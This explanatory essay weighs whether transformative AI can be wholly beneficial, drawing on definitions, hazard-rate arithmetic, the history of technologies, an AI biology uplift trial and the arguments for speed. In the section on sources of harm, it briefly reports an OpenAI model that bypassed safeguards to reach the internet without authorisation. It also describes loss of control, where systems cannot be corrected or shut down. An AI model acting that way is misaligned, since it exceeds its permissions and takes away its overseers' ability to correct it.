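# Whether transformative AI can be wholly beneficial, and what foresight can do about its harms

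## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The people trying to build it expect both great good and serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also fears loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Whether such a technology can be wholly beneficial depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what "wholly beneficial" means.

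### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that in 2016 was planning to make AI risk a priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, then gives a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that brings on such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Because the test measures effects on the world, an AI system can pass it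 without resembling a human mind.

Others define transformative AI by economic measures alone. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* reports that the researcher Ajeya Cotra looks for growth in gross world product of 20 to 30 percent a year. These definitions are easier to check, but they can miss major political changes. For example, a surveillance system that permanently ended political dissent might barely affect either measure, yet it could still meet Karnofsky's definition.

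Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found all the existing definitions of transformative AI somewhat ambiguous and drew on economic history to clarify the term. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy. Nuclear weapons did not spread this way, but they permanently changed war and diplomacy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that such technologies all bring "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Removing electricity now, for example, would very likely kill a vast number of people. A society that cannot undo such a change has to live with the technology's harms or find some way to repair them.

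### Three readings of "wholly beneficial"

In the strict sense, a wholly beneficial technology has benefits and does not seriously harm even one person, whether by design, accident, misuse or side effect. Amodei is hopeful about AI but does not claim that it will meet this standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, though the right choices "can make them very small".

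On a looser reading, AI need only be net beneficial, doing more good than harm in total. A system that cured a million people and destroyed the livelihoods of ten thousand others would meet this standard on most ways of counting, but fail the strict one. The total doesn't show who gains and who loses. A large enough benefit can also offset a chance of disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons this way about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and his models often favour accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. These results depend heavily on his counting mainly people already alive, all of whom will die of something if medicine stays as it is.

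Many people who ask whether AI can be beneficial actually want to know whether humanity can get the cures and the wealth without the worst dangers. The main one is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Amodei's "very small" answers this question. He holds that the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The leaders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, state a condition instead of a prediction. They write in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

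Both companies make money from the technology, so their confidence that it can go well is weak evidence on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless builders can make the risks much worse, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution are enough to make them acceptable.

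An answer on one reading does not settle the others. AI could be net beneficial in expectation and still carry a one-in-ten chance of extinction. It could also cause no existential catastrophe and still do more harm than good, for instance if a billion people slowly lost their work and political influence and got little in return.

### Where the harm comes from

Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with AI, such as when a political group uses it to run a disinformation campaign or a government uses it for mass surveillance. More capable systems make more kinds of misuse possible. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of someone using AI to design a bioweapon without doing most of the complicated research now required.

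Accidents happen when a system fails or acts differently from what its makers or users intended. Our World in Data cites an AI system used by the Dutch authorities, which wrongly flagged an estimated 26,000 parents for childcare benefit fraud. Many poor families suffered hardship, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. On the strict reading, then, AI as a whole has already failed to be wholly beneficial, and only the size and kind of later harms remain uncertain.

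Loss of control is the extreme form of accident. People give a powerful system a goal, the system pursues what they specified instead of what they wanted, and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Researchers call the difficulty of preventing this the alignment problem. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a small-scale case from 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI could still respond to that incident, but researchers worry about a catastrophic loss of control that nobody can reverse.

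Other harms can occur even when nobody intends them and the technology works as designed. AISafety.info gives the example of image generators, which give consumers enjoyable pictures and make it harder for artists to find work. The artists lose work because the product succeeds. Power can become concentrated in the same way. If a handful of companies control the systems that everyone else depends on for work and defence, those companies gain power over society that no voter gave them, even if none of their founders sought it.

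These sources of harm call for different remedies. Amodei argues that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and test, and that preventing loss of control depends on careful training, methods for looking inside a model, and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This engineering does little for the artists. Mowshowitz similarly observes that safeguards on today's systems solve most of the problems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". So even a developer that eliminated misuse and accidents would not have made AI wholly beneficial in the strict sense, because some people would still lose out from a product that works, and someone would have to compensate them.

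### How risk adds up over time

A statement such as "the risk is 10 percent" means little without a time period. Economists who model catastrophes therefore use a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how to convert a monthly hazard rate into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 make a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), where e ≈ 2.718, or about 11 percent. The answer is a little under 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. This difference matters mainly over long periods, when even a small monthly rate produces a large total probability. Ten years at the same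 rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent.

A probability can also be converted back into a hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a worked example in which a year and a half of AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That figure is the group's judgment, not a measurement. Gan converts it into a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which averages nearly 8 percent a month. As one example of a limit, the same group gives a cap of 1 percent per month on the existential risk that each leading company may create. Because hazards from separate sources add, three companies running at the cap for a year would together produce a cumulative hazard of 0.36, or a probability of about 30 percent.

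What slowing down achieves depends on the kind of risk, and Bostrom distinguished two kinds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision. If we cannot deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. Transition risk, which Gan and some others call step risk, comes from the move to a new condition, however long the move takes. An AI model already in use creates state risk, since every further month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates transition risk.

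Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the step to a much stronger model adds 0.30 however fast developers take it. If they take a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.42 and the probability of catastrophe is about 34 percent. If they take two years and do nothing useful with the extra time, the hazard rises to 0.54 and the probability to about 42 percent. If the slower schedule instead lets safety researchers halve both hazards, the total is 0.27 and the probability is about 24 percent.

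Delay improves safety only if it adds protection, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Stopping development altogether removes transition risk while the pause lasts, but the models already in use continue to create state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model to argue more generally that once any risky technology exists, stopping development is not perfectly safe, and further development can lower the danger by bringing protective technology sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety.

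### Foresight and forecasting

Forecasting assigns a probability or a date to a specified event. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Anyone will be able to check in 2036 whether it arrived, but a single outcome can't refute a 10 percent forecast, so judging a forecaster requires a long record of forecasts.

Foresight, which is wider than prediction, is organised effort to identify a technology's possible effects early enough to act on them. It succeeds if people are ready. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought lists challenges that a very rapid advance in AI could bring, including a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new kinds of weapons, and disputes over the rights of digital beings. Forethought argues that many of these should not be expected to go well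 unless people prepare. A government could draft laws against a takeover without knowing when one might become possible, and even an accurate date for transformative AI would not be enough to identify which workers will lose their jobs.

Still, foresight needs some forecasting, because nobody can prepare for everything and a rough sense of what is likely to happen soon helps set priorities. Foresight can also succeed when a forecast turns out false, as when people heed a warning and prevent the harm.

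Foresight is also limited. Our World in Data says that developers can build an AI that avoids any particular problem they foresee, but that foreseeing all of the harmful consequences is hard. Forethought's list includes destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated, but a planner can do little with that entry.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI already speeds up scientific work and helps to find treatments. It has also begun to speed up its own development, which leaves less time to foresee harms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing that progress. In November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published findings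 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but might be able to "in the near future". The same day, Anthropic confirmed that it had postponed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

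### Four views on what to do

Some people want to develop AI quickly. They argue that people will die during a delay from diseases that AI might have cured, and that the benefits justify accepting considerable danger. Others want development to stop, or nearly stop, until researchers know how to control what they are building. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the present course to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. A third group wants to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that the protection arrives in time, a policy known as differential technological development. A fourth group would correct harms as they appear, arguing that people learn what a technology does mostly by using it. This approach works only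 for harms that leave someone able to correct them.

One person can hold parts of several views. Amodei, for example, thinks a complete stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants development to slow down. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

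## Why powerful technologies bring harm with their benefits

All four views rest on the assumption that a technology as powerful as AI will do some harm, however well people build it. The usual argument for this has four parts. People can use a capability for harmful purposes as well as good ones. Powerful technologies depend on complex systems, which fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. People change their behaviour in response to a technology, which can cause damage that nobody intended. Finally, some people gain from a technology while others lose, so it can work as planned and still ruin someone.

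If any one of these four claims is true of a technology, that technology is not wholly beneficial in the strict sense. Each claim can therefore have exceptions, and the argument fails only if some technology is an exception to all four. The argument shows that someone will suffer serious harm, but not how much harm there will be.

### Capabilities without a fixed purpose

Shortly before the First World War, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch worked out how to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia on an industrial scale. Farmers now use fertiliser made from this ammonia to grow food for roughly half of humanity. Ammonia is also a raw material for explosives, and it allowed Germany to keep making munitions after a British blockade cut off its supply of Chilean nitrates. Nobody could have designed the process to supply fertiliser but not explosives, because both are made from the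 same molecule.

Technologies differ in how easily they can be used for harm as well as good, a property called dual use. An AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, but reading glasses are of little use for causing harm.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg rejected the idea that technology itself is neutral and that only its users do good or harm. In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) included among his "truisms" a "first law", that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, complain that his own explanation hardly makes the law clear. He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances.

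Kranzberg illustrates his law with the insecticide DDT. Farmers and health workers used it to protect crops and kill disease-carrying insects, and people later discovered that it threatened birds, fish and the food chain. Western countries banned it, since they could afford substitutes, but India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500. A ban that made sense in the West could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in India. Even complete knowledge of DDT's chemistry would therefore not be enough to judge whether it was beneficial without knowing where people would use it and what alternatives they could afford.

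### Accidents that designers miss

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argues that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, so operators have little time to work out what is happening. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone can stop them.

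Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be extremely serious.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), safety engineers at MIT, accept much of Perrow's diagnosis in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or make its parts less dependent on one another. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller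 has time to correct a mistake. Designers can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

This is a good answer to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't mean there will be no accidents. Tightly coupled designs are often more capable and efficient, so builders have a reason to choose them. Engineers also know least about the newest technology. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle, whose most critical components numbered just over 4,000, flew with more than 3,000 waivers. Each waiver permitted flight despite a problem that engineers had not completely resolved.

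### How people respond

In his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. They may not know enough, or may assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects, or their values may require the action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes and so become false. More research would reduce ignorance, but it would do little for people who have a strong interest in ignoring the consequences.

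The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, is the standard example of a technology that backfired because of how people responded to it. Eli Whitney patented his version in 1794. According to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*, the machine reduced the labour of removing seeds but not of growing and picking cotton. Cotton became so profitable that planters wanted more land and more enslaved people to work it. The United States had six slave states in 1790 and fifteen in 1860. Over the same period, the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to around 4 million, according to the Eli Whitney Museum and Workshop's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*. Demand for cotton land also helped drive the expulsion of Native American tribes from the Southeast in the 1830s, in which more than 8,000 people died.

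When a machine makes one step of a process cheaper, producers expand the whole process and need more labour for the steps that no machine can do. The Eli Whitney Museum and Workshop holds that Whitney could not have predicted the outcome. He may not have been able to predict its scale, but he knew that planters wanted a way to make cotton profitable, and their plantations ran on slavery.

The gin itself may have caused less of this than the familiar story suggests. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, which argues against its own title, points out that older roller gins worked and stayed in wide use into the 1820s. By 1802, before Whitney's design could have had much effect, the United States was already Britain's largest supplier of cotton. Demand from Britain's mechanised textile mills drove the expansion far more than any one gin did. This weakens the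 case against Whitney, but technology still contributed to the harm, since the mills were new machines too. The harm came from several inventions together, in a society that allowed slavery.

### Who gains and who loses

Planters, mill owners and buyers of cheap cloth gained from cotton, while enslaved workers and expelled tribes bore the worst losses. Efforts to repair a harm can also shift it elsewhere. Kranzberg describes how American factories built chimneys hundreds of feet high to keep soot off nearby towns, but the gases fell as acid rain on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

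Economists often reply that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This is true of many losses of income, but no payment can compensate people who have died. A government that actually paid the compensation could bring a technology much closer to harming nobody, provided the money reached people while they could still use it. Kranzberg notes that industrial workers' living standards rose in the long run, which was little comfort to those who had suffered in the early factories.

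### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether an invention could destroy civilisation. He compares creativity to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because a technology can't be un-invented. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

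Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no world authority can reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

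He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to do it, for example because whichever state strikes first will survive.
- **Type 2b:** a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. His example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one.
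- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden danger, and people who sincerely expect it to do more good than harm use it and turn out to be wrong. A physics experiment might unexpectedly destroy the planet.

Type 1 depends heavily on how many people can make a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in ten million would use one if they could make it. If only 10,000 specialists have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If a billion people have it, the expected number is 100, even though the share of people willing to attack is the same.

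It is hard to see what evidence could refute the hypothesis, since no run of harmless inventions proves that the urn has no black ball in it. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but maintains that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The urn is a slightly misleading picture, because a ball's colour depends on what people have already drawn. A pathogen that would devastate a world without vaccines might be manageable in one that can make them within days. Bostrom allows for this when he says that protective technology can close vulnerabilities, but it means that the order of inventions matters as well as the contents of the urn.

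Bostrom's remedies have met more resistance. He thinks that a general capacity to deal with technologies that make mass destruction easy would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, though he also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that some black balls exist but denies that state-enforced universal surveillance would help. There are good reasons to doubt that it would, since a government with such powers could itself become the danger, and its repression could radicalise people who would otherwise have harmed nobody. These are objections to the remedy, however, and the world could be vulnerable even if no good remedy exists.

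### Technologies that come close to harmless

The smallpox vaccine may be the best counterexample to the idea that great benefits require great harm, but even it killed some of the people who received it. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination eradicated it by 1980. The vaccine used a live virus and killed roughly one in every million first-time recipients. With so many users, some deaths were practically certain. If a treatment kills each user with probability p, the chance that all n users survive is (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-million risk and a hundred million users, this is about e^(−100), or effectively zero.

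After smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped vaccinating the public. Most people alive today therefore have no immunity, and the virus would be a far more effective weapon now than in 1900. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign, secretly prepared smallpox for use in war. Laboratories in Russia and the United States still keep samples. No one has used them in an attack, and even if the risk of an attack counts against the vaccine, it is small compared with the lives saved.

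Anaesthesia spared surgical patients pain and made long operations possible, but it killed some early patients. Fentanyl, which doctors still use in surgery, has also become a street drug that has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. Iodised salt prevents goitre and protects children's developing brains. But when it went on sale in the United States in the 1920s, some older people who had long lacked iodine developed overactive thyroids, and some of them died. Oral rehydration solution, a mixture of sugar, salts and clean water for people with severe diarrhoea, has saved tens of millions of lives. Its worst harm is probably that a parent who adds far too much salt can poison a child.

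So none of the four is completely harmless, but the last two come very close. Harm therefore doesn't always grow in proportion to benefit, though people sometimes make this stronger claim.

A tool's narrowness partly explains why it does little harm, but a better predictor is how little other people can do with its output. The cotton gin did only one job, and its harm came from what the cotton fibre made profitable. Rehydration solution works inside the patient who drinks it, and then its effects largely stop, whereas cotton fibre and ammonia are inputs that other people turn into something else for their own reasons. General-purpose technologies are prone to harm almost by definition, because their usefulness comes from what others can do with them. Developers can restrict some uses, but every restriction that works makes the technology a little less general.

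### From every technology so far to every possible one

If historians examined 1,000 powerful technologies and found that every one had seriously harmed somebody, that would be strong evidence that AI will too, but only weak evidence that every possible technology will. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the difference. If all n cases so far have gone the same way, and we began with no idea how common such cases are, the chance that the next m cases all will too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 harmful technologies, the chance that the next one seriously harms somebody is about 99.9 percent, but the chance that all of the next 1,000 do is only about 50 percent.

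The same calculation is less comforting for black balls. After 1,000 inventions without one, the chance that the next is black is about 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is again about half. These figures are only illustrative, since later inventions may be more powerful than earlier ones and better protected against. But they show that someone who cites history to argue that AI will harm somebody can't dismiss history when it suggests that civilisation usually survives, and that neither record supports predictions very far into the future.

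Understanding how technologies cause harm tells us more about AI than counting the harms does. AI serves many purposes, runs in complex systems, changes what people do, and affects billions of people unequally. Each of these can cause harm, and it would be remarkable if AI escaped all four. Estimating how much harm it will do, however, requires evidence about particular dangers.

### AI and biological misuse

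Biology is a good test of AI's dual use, because the knowledge that helps a student study a virus might help someone else make a weapon. AI models do very well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models also help novices do practical lab work.

In a trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and staff gave them no technical instruction. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

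The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people in either group succeeded that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages monitored. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered a novice's chances somewhat, or more than doubled them.

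The benefit may have been modest partly because the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

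Models have improved since the trial. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment doesn't contradict the trial, which tested only novices. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice, so AI may help experts with dangerous work well before it turns beginners into experts. If so, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would grow slowly at first, and the early danger would come mainly from states and organised groups that already employ scientists.

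## The case for moving fast

People who want to develop AI quickly compare the harm it may do with the harm of going without it, and conclude that a slower pace would leave more people sick, poor and unprotected. They do not usually claim that AI will harm nobody. Even the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), whose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is probably the best-known statement of this view, promises only "not Utopia, but close enough".

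### The victims of delay

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". About 60 million people die every year. If medicine developed with AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

If slower AI development delayed a cure, nobody could identify the people who died as a result, because their deaths would be recorded as ordinary cancers and infections. But when a product kills someone, there is a known victim and often a lawsuit. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something good, as critics of drug regulation have complained for decades.

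Fortune (2023) objected that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That objection was fair in 2023 but is weaker now, because companies use the same general models to write software and to search for new enzymes, so a limit on the most capable models would slow some medical research too. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end. This objection still holds, because a fair assessment has to count both the victims of the technology and the victims of delay.

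### What growth has done

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. Gains since 1800 are some evidence for his view. In that year, more than 40% of the world's children died before age five, and most people lived in extreme poverty. Today about 4% of children die that young, and roughly 10% of people are extremely poor.

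The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes accounted for only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and public health campaigns, which poor countries could adopt before they grew rich. Governments ran many of the campaigns, so Preston's estimate supports Andreessen's faith in technology better than his faith in markets.

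Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value their technologies create. If AI followed this pattern, most of its value would go to the rest of society. But the estimate is only an average over past technologies. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the question.

### Safety through trial and error

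The most careful defence of risk-taking is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which predates modern AI. Wildavsky, a political scientist, compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning enough from it to be better protected next time. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience usually works better.

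Wildavsky argued that people discover most dangers by running into them. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his work in *Reason*, describes how a free society lets very large numbers of people take small risks. Some come to harm, and everyone else learns what to avoid. An authority that forbids these risks also prevents people from discovering the dangers. Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for allowing only what someone has already shown to be safe.

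Caution can also replace a known danger with an unknown one. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, summarises one writer's example of a ban on a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Manufacturers may replace it with a chemical that scientists know much less about.

In *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1980), Wildavsky also observed that people were living longer than ever and were healthier at any given age, so society was clearly doing something right. Richer people can buy better food, safer homes and more medical care, so a rule that makes people poorer may shorten some lives while it saves others. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports in *Risks in the Modern World* that he concluded from this that safety rules must, at a minimum, save more people than they kill.

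A hypothetical rule prevents 20 deaths a year and costs $1 billion. If every $25 million of lost income leads to one extra death, the rule's cost would cause 40 deaths and the rule fails the test. At $100 million per death, the cost would cause only 10, so the rule passes. The test is reasonable, but the result depends on a number that economists find hard to estimate, partly because poverty makes people ill and illness also makes them poor.

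James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy, applies Wildavsky's argument to AI in *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!). He argues that rich and technologically advanced countries can solve problems as they arise, so they don't need perfect foresight, which is impossible anyway. He concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", and cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model in support. He accepts some regulation, but prefers targeted measures to a general slowdown. The proposals he lists include better security at AI companies to stop China from stealing their discoveries.

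The US administration has also favoured speed. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that democracies with weak technology lose to authoritarian rivals, which gives governments another reason to hurry.

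### The promised cures

How much people would lose from a delay depends on how much good AI would do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expected doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and thought cancer deaths might fall by 95 percent or more and the human lifespan might double. He described these predictions as guesses and said the details would almost certainly be wrong.

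The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory experiments, and runs as millions of copies.

Amodei starts from the claim that a few major discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of bacteria's immune system in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at once, and Amodei guesses that they could come at least ten times as fast. He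 doubts that a hundredfold gain is possible, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Making major discoveries at ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years would bring the 50 to 100 years of progress Amodei predicts only if the rest of biology sped up as much. If the discoveries produce half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the overall rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the usual one, and ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei assumes that the rest mostly follows from the discoveries. Clinical trials could still slow it down, though he argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect the effect. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

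It is too early to judge the forecast. Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he still thought it could be as little as one or two years away, or possibly much further. If it arrived in 2027, the compressed century should be complete between 2032 and 2037. People may never agree on when powerful AI arrived, which would make the forecast hard to refute. An earlier check is the rate of major discoveries, which should rise from about one a year to about ten soon after powerful AI arrives.

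### What had arrived by late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had copies of Claude survey reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). One copy noticed an odd series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Some 950 copies worked for 21 hours on a search that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

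The arrangement looks like CRISPR, so Amodei suggested it might offer a new way to edit genes, but nobody yet knows what the arrangement does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologist Aaron Engelhart calls the results very interesting but preliminary, and notes that they do not demonstrate gene editing.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established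 evidence that the company used his work. The dispute matters to the case for speed as well as to credit, because if Mestre is right, human researchers had already found the system and Claude sped up its publication more than its discovery.

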